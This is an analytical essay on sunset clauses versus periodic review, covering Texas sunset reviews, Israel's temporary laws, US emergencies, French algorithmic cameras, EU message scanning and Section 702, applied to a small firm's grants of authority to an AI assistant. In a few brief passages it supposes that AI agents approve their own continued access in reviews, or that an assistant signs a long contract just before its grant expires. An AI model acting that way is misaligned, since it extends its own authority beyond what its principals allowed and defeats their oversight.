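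Expiry dates seem to get issues onto people's agendas. Gersen cites research finding that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs in Congress in 1992. An aide on the House Interior Committee told the researcher that the Price-Anderson Act, which covers liability for nuclear accidents, was about to expire and that this was the committee's agenda. An item on the agenda may still get little scrutiny, but it is more likely to be scrutinized than one that nobody has to discuss.

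Suppose the deadline doubles the share of grants that the company examines, from 30% to 60%. With *s* at 0.9, the number of grants settles at 125 instead of 154, and accidental losses fall from 5.6% to 3.2%. With *s* at 0.5, the company ends up with more grants, just over 60 instead of 49, and a larger share of them has been examined. The number rises because examiners keep four grants in five, while only half of the unexamined ones survive.

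One objection is that frequent deadlines use up people's limited attention. A committee chair who spends the session on expiring laws has less time for everything else. The bicycle firm's owner can think properly about four grants in an afternoon, but a manager with 150 will probably start to skim. Microsoft calls access reviews "often a checkbox exercise" and says that long lists with little context lead reviewers to rubber-stamp them. It was promoting an AI agent to help reviewers at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate the problem. Its complaint was about reviews, but people would have just as much reason to rubber-stamp a long list of expiring grants.

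Expiry can do worse than review. Suppose constant renewal requests wear people down until they examine only 10% of expiring grants, whereas they would examine 30% in an annual review. Expiry would then leave the company with more grants if people renewed more than about 96% of those they didn't examine. If they renewed all of them, the total would settle at 1,000, three times as many as under review.

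Shorter terms don't necessarily help. If the owner moves from yearly to quarterly expiry dates but examines only a quarter as many grants each time, she examines no more per year than before. She also has four times as many chances to click "extend" without thinking, or to let a grant she needs expire.

### Systems that combine the two

In a review with removal on silence, reviewers go through a list on a schedule, and anyone they don't approve loses access. This counts as expiry in the model, even if the company calls it a review. A reviewer who selects the whole list and clicks "Approve" renews the grants without examining them, and one who never opens the email lets them lapse.

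Microsoft gives an example of a three-stage review for when many people hold an exception to a rule. Those people first say whether they still need it. Managers then review those who said yes, and the group's owners review those the managers approved. Access is removed if there is no response. This saves the later reviewers a lot of work, because people who no longer care about the exception tend not to answer. This process would be much less useful if AI agents held the exception and answered for themselves, since an agent could say yes every time, whether or not any person still wanted it to have access.

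Under expiry with automatic extension, the grant has an end date, but the software extends it unless someone objects. This puts *s* at or near 1, so the company ends up with the same number of grants as under review.

Microsoft's "Take recommendations" option falls somewhere between the two, because recent use can decide what happens when reviewers don't respond. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* explains that the software applies its recommendations to everyone the reviewers missed. An administrator can have it recommend removal for anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days, and automated sign-ins count as well as manual ones. Like Google's rule for unused refresh tokens, this removes abandoned access but would never end the access of an assistant that signs in every day.

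*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers compare the costs and benefits of major American regulations at regular intervals. Manns thinks each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, may be best placed to do this. The default would change only if a review found that a regulation did more harm than good. The agency would then have to rescind the regulation, modify it or justify it again with a new analysis.

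At the bicycle firm, an outside accountant might check the refund grant every year. If the assistant had paid out more in mistaken refunds than it saved in wages, the owner would have to end the grant, narrow it or explain in writing why she was keeping it. A useful grant wouldn't lapse just because she was busy in December. But if the accountant skipped the check, a harmful grant would continue too. Manns would limit the reviews to economically significant regulations, and a firm would likewise have to limit them to its most important grants.

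The owner can choose a different default for each grant. She could let the refund grant lapse unless she renews it, since an employee can take over small refunds the same morning. A sudden lapse of the supplier grant could leave the firm without brake cables. She might keep that grant under review and pay the accountant to look at it, or give it an expiry date with a wind-down period like the one in Texas.

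## What legislatures do when a sunset date arrives

How much an expiry date achieves depends largely on how often people renew authority without reviewing it. American state legislatures offer evidence on this, because they have been renewing and ending agencies under sunset laws since 1976. Most agencies continue past their expiry dates. That could mean the reviews are a formality, or that most agencies are worth keeping.

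### How to recognise real reconsideration

If a legislature continues 90 of 100 agencies that reach their expiry dates, it may have studied all 100 and found that the state no longer needed ten of them. It may also have studied none, and ten lapsed because a clerk left them out of the renewal bill. In the earlier notation, where *a* is the share of agencies examined, *e* is the share of those rejected, and *s* is the share of unexamined agencies renewed, the renewal rate is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*s*. This equals 90% in the first case, where *a* is 1 and *e* is 0.1, and in the second, where *a* is 0 and *s* is 0.9.

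A careful legislature may renew nearly every agency it reviews. Texas reviews an average of 22 agencies in each two-year cycle. If 95% of agencies deserve to continue, a perfect reviewer would end about one per cycle. In roughly a third of cycles (0.95 to the power of 22 is 0.32), the reviewer would end none, and the record for that cycle would be the same as that of a legislature that approves every agency automatically.

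Real reconsideration means that somebody with the power to refuse looks at what the agency has done with its authority, and might refuse because of it. Nobody can count that directly, but it should leave traces of four kinds:

- **Terminations:** the share of agencies or laws that end, leaving out those that lapse because people forgot them.
- **Amendments:** the share that continue with different powers, duties or leadership.
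- **New information:** reports, testimony and data that nobody would have produced without the date.
- **Time:** the hours that staff and legislators spend on each item.

Any one of these traces can mislead. A legislature needs no judgement to end a committee that last met ten years ago, and staff may spend months on a report that no legislator reads. But a review that leaves all four traces is hard to dismiss as routine.

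### Texas since 1977

Texas has carried out 603 sunset reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission. The state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54 (9%). In the other 84% or so, the agency carried on. If every agency faced those odds once every 12 years, half would survive four reviews, or 48 years. The odds of ending are probably somewhat higher for agencies that can lapse, since the 603 include some reviews of bodies without an expiry date.

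Texas looks much more active if one counts amendments. Since 2001 the legislature has passed 80% of the statutory changes recommended by the Sunset Advisory Commission. The commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) lists 100 new statutory provisions and 106 instructions to management for the 12 bodies reviewed before the 2025 session, or about 17 changes per body. For example, the prison system must now plan for the buildings and capacity it will need, and the parole board must collect and analyse data on its work. Some of the changes probably took little thought, because the commission has a set of standard recommendations for all agencies, such as rules on conflicts of interest. The commission later checks whether agencies have made the changes, as its *Implementation of 2023 Sunset Recommendations* (2025) explains.

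Two of the eight sunset bills failed in 2025. The Texas Lottery Commission ended because it had an expiry date. The Texas Ethics Commission had only a review date, so it continues without the changes in its bill, and its next review is 12 years away.

Legislators let the lottery agency lapse deliberately. Sunset staff had found it passive in critical functions, and the Sunset Advisory Commission ordered a second review of its leadership and of couriers, companies that buy lottery tickets for customers. Legislators then let the agency's sunset bill die and passed another bill, which moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and banned the couriers. The lottery program will end on 1 September 2029 unless the legislature continues it, so its next sunset date is four years away instead of the usual 12. This is a very clear case of real reconsideration, although a legislature that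 dissatisfied might have abolished the agency even without a sunset date.

But the authority to run a lottery still exists, and it now belongs to the licensing department, which had already taken on a great deal. A review in 2020–21 found that decades of receiving new or troubled programs had left the department with little room for more. Moving authority from one body to another can shorten the list of agencies without reducing what the state does.

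Scheduled reviews can also miss outdated laws for decades. Texas had been running sunset reviews for four decades when the commission's staff found that the state was still regulating alcohol under laws that had hardly changed since 1935. The 2018–19 review that produced this finding cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission estimates that its work has saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for each dollar it received. A single item can dominate these estimates. Nearly all of the $135 million that the commission expects from the 2025 session comes from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programs faster. That may be an excellent reform, but it has little to do with whether Texas still needs a prison department.

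### Why many states gave up

In 1988 and 1989, Kearney surveyed the 36 states with general sunset laws. Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reports that the laws had ended some agencies but that the many changes to agencies mattered more. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994), which draws on Kearney's survey, reports that the states had ended at least 325 boards, agencies and other bodies by January 1989. Common Cause had counted 271 in 1982. If the two counts are comparable, the states ended about 45 bodies a year in the first six years and about eight a year in the next seven. They seem to have dealt with the easy cases first. Florida ended 90 agencies but created 104 over the same period.

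By then, 12 states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Some of them had ended many agencies, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas, so a lack of results doesn't explain the repeals very well. Kearney found that all the states that dropped out, except Illinois, had legislatures with little capacity for such intensive reviews, with part-time members and few professional staff. Alabama's legislature took on more reviews than it could seriously carry out.

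Daniels also cites earlier research by Hamm and Robertson, who found that states with less professional legislatures were more likely to adopt sunset laws. So the legislatures that most wanted help supervising agencies were often the least able to do the work. The bicycle firm's owner has the same problem if she is too busy to review her grants or examine the renewals.

Cost was another reason for ending sunset programs. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina ended its program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained in revenue by eliminating programs. It also cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that responded had used a sunset process at some point, and half of those had dropped it. South Carolina's test seems too narrow, because a review that stops an agency from doing harm can be worth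 its cost even if the state gains no revenue. Still, *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that a review and the legislature's response to it can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work.

Baugus and Bose also collected the results of recent reviews in 11 states:

| State | Years | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
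| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington | 2007–2014 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | 2010–2014 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | Various, 2007–2014 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| **All 11 states** | | **505** | **104** | **21%** |

Ohio accounts for most of the terminations because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%, and without Texas as well, it falls to 7%. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 individual reviews. Seven ended in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five in renewal without them, and two in abolition, while the legislature postponed one decision. They call this sample unscientific, but it fits Kearney's finding that changes are more common than terminations.

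Other evidence suggests that reviews can affect the agencies that survive them. Two-thirds of respondents to Common Cause's survey thought that agencies had become more efficient and accountable, although the organisation was hardly neutral, since its members had drafted the original law. Marvel (1988), in *The impact of sunset review*, studied the licensing of estate agents and concluded that sunset review seemed able to change how an occupation handles licences. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981*, describes the state's first five years of reviews as trial and error, with some mistakes, before the process became cost-effective.

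### Temporary laws in Israel

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, attaches end dates to individual laws and has no general schedule of reviews like the one in Texas. In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov used several methods to study how these laws work in practice. Supporters of temporary laws often describe them as experiments in which legislators try a rule for a few years, gather evidence, and then decide whether to keep it.

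The Knesset seldom seems to have used temporary laws to improve regulation. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) writes that the study's findings cast doubt on the supposed link between temporary laws and better regulation, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, a summary he wrote before the article appeared. Most of the temporary laws in the study expired, although scholars had commonly assumed that legislatures nearly always extend them.

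Many laws in Israel therefore expire with little sign that the legislature learns from them, since a law can end without anybody studying it. Some laws also deal with a passing problem and would have become irrelevant anyway, so their expiry is weak evidence that the date prompted a judgement. A lapse still limits accumulated authority, though, even if nobody made a judgement.

Temporary laws also became much more common, rising from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset (1949–51) to 15.41% in the nineteenth (2013–15). This may be partly because temporary laws are easier to pass, as Gersen expected. In *The political turmoil*, an article on the news site Shomrim, Bar-Siman-Tov says that governments sometimes use temporary provisions to get past disagreements within their own ranks. If some of those laws would have failed without an end date, the end dates helped create authority as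 well as limit it. The number of temporary laws rose dramatically during the pandemic, according to *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

### Emergencies that the president renews

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 puts an expiry date and a periodic review on the same power. Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to special powers in many other laws, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president sends Congress a notice that it will continue and publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Each house of Congress must also meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end the emergency.

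Presidents have renewed many emergencies year after year. The one that President Carter declared in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, is still in force after more than 40 renewals. Officials make sure that the renewal notice goes out on time because letting an emergency expire would have consequences such as ending a sanctions program. But Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months for decades, and an emergency stays in force even if Congress skips a review.

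Any one of these many renewals may have been justified, since a president may have good reasons to keep sanctions on a government that hasn't changed its conduct. But the president both holds the power and decides whether to renew it, and he needs only to issue a short notice to do so. Congress intended to be able to end an emergency by itself, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 invalidated that kind of procedure. Congress then changed the Act, and a resolution to end an emergency now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution. In 2023 Congress passed a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency, and President Biden signed it.

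A company would make the same mistake if it let the department that relies on an AI system renew the system's authority every year with a form. The deadline would ensure only that somebody filled in the form. If the board wants the decision made by someone who might refuse, it has to choose a person who doesn't benefit from the renewal.

### Sunset provisions and the amount of regulation

Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, come closest to a statistical test of expiry against periodic review. They compared the American states on six measures of regulation, including a ranking by *Forbes* magazine, spending on enforcement, the number of regulations challenged in the state's supreme court, and the number of new rules each year. They then tested whether 15 features of state procedure were associated with more or less regulation. These features included a sunset provision and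 two kinds of periodic review without expiry, one by the agency itself and one by someone else.

States with a sunset provision had less regulation on all six measures, and each difference was statistically significant at the 10% level or better. Periodic review by the agency was associated with less regulation on only one measure, and review by another body with less regulation on none. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2016), the published version of the study, also concludes that sunset provisions are the most effective means of reducing state regulation.

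This looks like good evidence that expiry has an effect that review doesn't, but the study compares states at one time, not before and after they adopted a sunset provision. States whose voters and politicians dislike regulation may both write fewer rules and adopt sunset provisions. Sobel and Dove rightly say that if heavily regulated states are the ones that adopt strict reviews, this would work against their result. A dislike of regulation would work in its favour, and controlling for the Democratic Party's share of the vote, as they do in some versions, can only partly correct for that.

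The data are also limited. Counts of new rules were available for only 28 states, and with four social and political variables added, Sobel and Dove estimate 20 numbers from 28 observations. When they measure totals instead of amounts per head and control for population, the sunset result is statistically significant on three of the six measures.

Tennessee makes the result harder to interpret. New rules there expire after a year, but the legislature extends nearly all of them in an annual bill, much as Britain once used single acts to continue many expiring laws. Sobel and Dove cite an earlier finding that the legislature let only one rule expire between 2005 and 2010. The provision may still discourage agencies from writing rules they would struggle to defend. If so, expiry reduces new authority but leaves existing authority largely in place. Or the provision may do very little, and something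 else may explain why states like Tennessee regulate less.

### A very large effect on output

Jones and Quandt (2025), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, looked for economic effects of sunset laws using data on American states from 1963 to 2022. Their main method compares changes in output in states that adopted a sunset law with changes over the same years in states that hadn't. They associate sunset laws for agencies with an increase of roughly 27 to 60% in real GDP per head over time, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives the lower figure as about $9,000 per person within ten years.

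Sunset laws are unlikely to have caused a gain of 27% over ten years. That would take about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, more than doubling a state's growth, since American output per head has grown by around 2% a year over the long run. Yet the 36 states had ended only about 325 bodies by 1989, and many of the bodies that states review are small licensing boards. Baugus and Bose also cite a dissertation by Waller (2009), which found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

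Oil is one possible alternative explanation. Alaska adopted its sunset law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming all adopted theirs between 1976 and 1979, shortly before or during a steep rise in oil prices, whereas Michigan and Ohio, whose factories were struggling, did not. A comparison that doesn't fully account for this would attribute some of the effects of the energy boom to sunset laws. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect is meaningfully smaller when he and Jones exclude poorly matched states, and that the effect is small or even negative in some groups of states.

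Even if sunset dates reliably affected economic output, that effect wouldn't show whether legislatures had reconsidered the agencies. A legislature could examine 20 agencies carefully, keep all of them, and leave GDP unchanged, or it could help the economy by accidentally letting a harmful licensing board lapse.

The study's account of timing is more believable than its estimate of the effect's size. Quandt finds that the gains taper off about five years after adoption. He suggests that the first reviews clear a backlog of low-value agencies, and that agencies then learn how to survive and the process becomes routine. The slowdown in terminations after 1982 fits this explanation, as do the savings in Texas. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that estimated savings there of about 27 dollars for each dollar spent on reviews up to 2009. The Sunset Advisory Commission's current figure is 17.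 If the two estimates are roughly comparable, the return since 2009 has been only about nine dollars for each dollar spent.

Tennessee also appears in this study, as the clearest success for expiry dates on rules, with a gain of about 3,000 dollars per person. The Cicero Institute credits the strict one-year limit, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the near-automatic extensions. The two studies also differ on whether the provision dates from 1982 or 1991.

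Much of this research comes from organisations that want less regulation. The Cicero Institute, where Quandt is chief economist, campaigns for state policies that it says will restore liberty. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* describes the Mercatus Center, which published Baugus and Bose's study and Sobel and Dove's working paper, as a free-market think tank. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and academic journals published both statistical studies, while Jones and Quandt have made their data and code public. But researchers who favour fewer rules may tend to treat a fall in regulation as success, even if nobody judged which rules to keep.

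### Sunset review as a bargaining tool

Baugus and Bose expected legislators to use sunset reviews to extract donations and favours from the industries under review. They found weak evidence for this in many states and concluded instead that legislators want a sunset date because it gives them influence over agencies that otherwise answer mainly to the governor.

A legislature creates an agency, but the governor's administration runs it, and the agency gradually moves towards the governor's priorities. In most states the legislators work part-time, so they know much less than the officials they are supposed to supervise. They can threaten to cut the agency's budget, but the agency often belongs to a larger department, and few people believe the legislature would cut a whole department's budget over one agency. A sunset date applies to the agency itself, and if its officials and supporters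 want it to continue, they need the legislature's votes, so they have to answer legislators' questions and make concessions. Carl Parker, a Texas senator, said that with a sunset date approaching, "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact".

This would explain why some states keep paying for reviews that end very few agencies. Legislators rarely need to carry out the threat if agencies believe it. Texas once let its dental board lapse when the board failed to reach a compromise that the legislature wanted. The state has a dental board again, with a review due in 2033, but other agencies could see that a lapse was possible.

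The evidence for this account is suggestive, and some of it comes from legislators, who naturally approve of a procedure that gives them more influence. If the account is right, amendments are also weaker evidence that legislators really reconsidered the agency's authority. A legislator might use the deadline to win a change for a constituent without considering whether the agency should have its powers. Still, bargaining requires somebody to pay attention to the agency, and an agency that expects hard questions may behave better between reviews.

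The bicycle firm's owner might gain something from the company that sells her assistant if it knows she could refuse to renew in December, but she has nothing to gain by threatening the assistant itself. A company board could use an expiry date to get information from a department head who would rather not discuss how much his AI systems now decide. In both cases the date puts pressure on people, and it works only if they think renewal might be refused.

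### When reviews were more than routine

The Texas lottery and dental cases suggest that the threat of termination has to be credible, but the threat is weaker for an agency that the state cannot do without. In 2009 the Texas legislature adjourned without continuing the Department of Transportation, and the governor had to call a special session. The state was predictably going to keep building roads. Bodies that cannot lapse may still benefit from a review. In 2025, for example, the Sunset Advisory Commission told four river authorities to improve their planning and contracting. A credible threat seems to matter most when someone has to ask whether a body should exist, or when legislators want changes that the body would resist.

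Dedicated staff matter because legislators rarely have time to investigate an agency themselves. In Texas, the commission's staff can uncover information that an agency has no reason to volunteer. Most of the states that dropped their sunset laws had few people to do this.

The number of items per cycle also matters. When Tennessee's legislature extends a year's worth of rules in one bill, nobody can give each rule much thought. Long lists don't prevent terminations, since Ohio reviewed 274 bodies in about six years and ended 79 of them. But many of the bodies Ohio reviewed were small boards and temporary committees, and finding that a committee has stopped meeting takes much less work than judging a busy agency.

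Texas has had all three conditions for decades, so its record cannot show which of them matters most. The commission's schedule may soon provide some evidence, because it has 16 reviews to complete for the 2027 session and 34 for 2029. If its staff doesn't grow, each review in the later cycle will get less than half as much time.

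## Three surveillance powers that reached their expiry dates

Texas puts end dates on whole agencies, but legislatures also put them on single powers that they find useful and somewhat worrying. Three of those dates passed between March 2025 and June 2026. France had let police and transport companies use software to analyse live camera images in public places. The European Union had let companies scan private messages for child abuse material. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had let intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad. Section 702 is included here, although it is not an AI power, because its lapse shows better than the other two how an activity can continue after its authority ends.

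All three powers lapsed, but this was not a striking success for expiry dates, because France and the EU have since restored their powers and the American agencies kept collecting data.

### Algorithmic cameras in France

The French Parliament allowed the experiment in May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, and set it to end on 31 March 2025. The software is not allowed to recognise faces. It detects a short list of events, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a surge in a crowd, and alerts an operator, who decides what to do. A prefect, the state's local representative, must authorise each use, and each authorisation lasts for a limited time.

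An evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in early 2025 that the results varied with the place, the position of the cameras and the kind of event. The software detected people in forbidden areas fairly well, but most of its alerts about abandoned objects in railway stations were false, and it had difficulty counting people in dense crowds. Senator Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie later said, in a debate covered by Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, that the software didn't work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven on abandoned objects.

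People drew opposite conclusions from this. In *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, a written question to the interior minister, the opposition deputy Lahmar objected to prolonging an experiment that had not proved itself. He cited a parliamentary finding that a massive human presence on the ground had been decisive for security at the Games. The rapporteur for a later bill told an Assemblée nationale committee that there had been too little time in 2024, and gave algorithmic video as her first example. A longer trial makes sense if the first was too short to show much, but supporters can make that argument after any inconclusive trial.

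Parliament first tried to extend the experiment in a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group that campaigns against the technology. The experiment had ended more than three weeks earlier. The government tried again in its bill on the 2030 Winter Games, and deputies were still debating the article on 16 December (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mardi 16 décembre 2025*, 2025). The resulting law revived the experiment until 31 December 2027, after a gap of at least eight months.

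In May 2026 the government returned to parliament with a bill on public order and everyday crime, known as RIPOST, that would move the end date to 2030 and allow the software in buildings open to the public. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, who had been head of the Paris police during the 2024 Games, told senators that the tool was indispensable and only helped operators who had too many screens to watch, and the Senate agreed with him.

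In June a committee of the Assembly deleted the article after Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued in *Amendement n° CL318* (2026) that the evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective. They also quoted a lawyer's warning that, because the system records each alert, an operator may have to justify ignoring one but not following it. If the lawyer is right, the software could gain influence over decisions without any change in the law, because the operators who are supposed to check it would find it safer to agree.

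The Assembly restored the article in July by adopting a government amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026). The government stressed that the purpose was still to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. It wanted to extend the experiment to political events, such as international summits, and exposed places, such as tourist sites. It argued that testing the software more often and in more varied settings would provide more information before the final evaluation. The idea came from a Senate inquiry that de La Gontrie had co-led, but by May she was accusing the government of making the experiment permanent without admitting it.

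The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the final law that summer. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), Article 50 extends the experiment to 2030 and covers buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, permanently or in exceptional circumstances. The interior minister chooses the buildings. Authorisations used to last a few weeks. They can now last three months, and prefects can renew them for as long as the threat persists. About 18 consecutive three-month authorisations would cover a building from the summer of 2026 to the end of 2030. This resembles just-in-time access, where each activation is short but eligibility lasts for years.

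So a renewal can widen a power as well as prolong it. An experiment planned for less than two years may now run for more than seven, with one gap, in more places and for longer at a time. The government might have wanted all this anyway, but the end date gave it the opportunity. To widen a permanent law, a minister has to find time for a new bill and explain why the old law isn't enough. Renewing a temporary law already requires a new bill, so the minister can cover more buildings by adding a paragraph to it.

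The government also proposed the second extension about 19 months before the experiment was due to end, so Parliament renewed the experiment before anyone could have learned much from the first extension. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps. The phrase fairly describes how delegation accumulates, whether or not anyone planned it.

A principal can guard against it by treating renewal and widening as separate decisions. The bicycle firm's owner could renew the refund grant on the same or narrower terms after a short check. Raising the limit from 50 dollars to 100 would need a new grant, with its own reasons and expiry date.

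Expiry dates do not help when people use a system without permission. In February 2026 the Assembly approved, at first reading and by 60 votes to 13, an experiment with similar software to catch shoplifters. Deputies had cut its proposed end date from 2031 to 2027. But Paul Midy, who had proposed the experiment, said that 2,000 to 3,000 shops were already using such software, which the law did not allow, according to Boursorama's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* (2026). Negotiators from the two houses later kept Midy's proposal out of RIPOST.

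### Message scanning in the European Union

EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of electronic messages. Until late 2020 they didn't apply to most messaging apps and webmail, and some companies routinely scanned what their users sent. When the EU extended the rules to those services, the scanning lost its legal basis. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption, or derogation, which allowed companies to scan for child sexual abuse material but didn't require them to. A permanent law was supposed to replace it, but the EU still had none in 2024, so it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

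The most reliable form of scanning computes a numerical fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This method cannot find new material, so some companies also use AI classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse or whether an adult in a chat is trying to groom a child. Classifiers make more mistakes because they judge material that nobody has looked at before.

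The child-protection argument for scanning is that police often learn about abuse only because a company reports an image. Victims who are very young or live with their abuser are unlikely to go to the police themselves. When scanning had no legal basis for some months in 2020 and 2021, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and reports about EU users to the American clearing house for child abuse material fell by more than half. Many reports concern copies of the same images, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that police rescued fewer children. But a fall that large almost certainly included cases that police would have wanted to investigate.

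Privacy advocates object that companies scan everybody's messages without suspicion or a judge's approval. At that scale, even a very accurate classifier will flag many innocent people's images. One that wrongly flags one harmless image in 100,000 would make 10,000 mistakes in a billion harmless images, and some of those would be beach photographs or pictures that a parent took for a doctor. The German federal police found that about half of the reports they received from the clearing house in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law.

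The evidence needed to weigh these two cases is thin. In its 2023 report on the exemption, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, admitted that it lacked the data to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies and governments had reported their figures inconsistently. The EU still extended the exemption a few months later. A good renewal procedure would have required consistent reporting first, or at least made the next extension depend on it.

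On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament called for narrowing the exemption and ending it in August 2027, earlier than the Commission had proposed, according to Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Talks with the Council, which represents national governments, failed. Later that month, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, and the exemption expired after 3 April.

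Some of those 311 members no doubt wanted the scanning to end, but Parliament and the Commission had both officially supported extending the exemption. It lapsed because they couldn't agree on the terms. Under periodic review, the same disagreement would have left the old exemption in force with its full scope, and the members who wanted it narrower would have had little to bargain with.

The deadline did not produce a permanent law either. The European Parliament says it had been ready to negotiate one since November 2023, but that the Council did not adopt a position until November 2025. Governments have less reason to finish a permanent law when they can extend a temporary one, so the end date was useful mainly for prompting a dispute over the extension.

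The EU restored the exemption in the summer of 2026, within months of its expiry. Because legislators can reverse a lapse in this way, an accidental lapse is less serious, but expiry dates are also a weaker limit on how much delegated authority accumulates.

But reviving a power can't undo all the harm caused by the gap. If a company stopped scanning in April, police may have missed a report that would have led them to a child, and restoring the exemption in the summer doesn't undo the months that child went without help. Such harm makes people reluctant to let a power lapse even when they have doubts about it.

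### Section 702 and the court's certification

Under Section 702, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of internet and telephone companies. They have nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Some targets are in touch with Americans, whose messages end up in the same database. The FBI can search that database for information about an American without a warrant. Lawmakers from both parties have been asking for a warrant requirement for almost two decades. Intelligence officials say it would make the program less effective and endanger national security.

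In 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. The renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches but also allowed the government to order more companies to help. The United States, like France, has therefore widened a surveillance power while renewing it.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Congress spent the spring failing to agree on a long renewal:

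| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Renewal for five years, or for 18 months | Both failed in the House |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Renewal for three years with limited reforms | House passed it, 235–191 |
| 30 April | Extension for about six weeks | Passed, with a House vote of 261–111 |
| 5 June | Taking up the House's three-year renewal | Senate refused, 47–52 |
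| 11 June | Another short extension | House rejected it, 198–218 |

According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), the three-year bill would have required federal law enforcement to get a lawyer's approval for targeted searches about Americans and to justify each one in writing. Misuse could have brought up to five years in prison. But the Speaker had added a ban on a digital currency issued by the central bank to win over members of his own party, and the Senate's leader refused to accept it.

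Section 702 lapsed on 12 June because Democrats who had long supported it would not extend it while Bill Pulte was due to become acting director of national intelligence. President Trump had chosen Pulte, a housing finance official, for the post. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who said that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans and compared this to giving a machine gun to a five-year-old. Only seven Democrats voted for the extension, and 19 Republicans voted against it, some because of privacy concerns.

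The Democrats objected to Pulte, and most of them had not changed their minds about the program. If Trump had announced his eventual nominee, Jay Clayton, a week earlier, Section 702 might well have survived. The appointment still had some bearing on the power, since a principal can sensibly trust one person with an authority and refuse it to another.

The collection continued anyway. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly sits in secret, approves certifications each year that govern what the agencies may collect and under which rules, most recently in March 2026. A transition rule in the legislation keeps such orders in force until their own end dates, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). That is 278 days after the authority lapsed.

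This continuation is less secure than the original power. In June, Himes pointed out that nobody had tested it in court. Rick Crawford, the head of the House intelligence committee, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and might stop cooperating. Early evidence suggests that they have mostly kept cooperating. In November, Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case companies began to refuse. He had a reason to stress that risk but no obvious reason to play down the lapse's effect so far.

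The court's certification is a *subsidiary authority*, meaning one issued under a larger grant, and it outlived that grant. If someone can issue a one-year subsidiary authority on the last day of a two-year grant, the grant can last three years in practice. At the bicycle firm, the assistant might sign a one-year contract for brake cables on 30 December, the day before its supplier grant expires. The firm would then buy from the assistant's chosen supplier until the following December. Tasks that an AI agent has started but not finished by the expiry date raise a similar problem.

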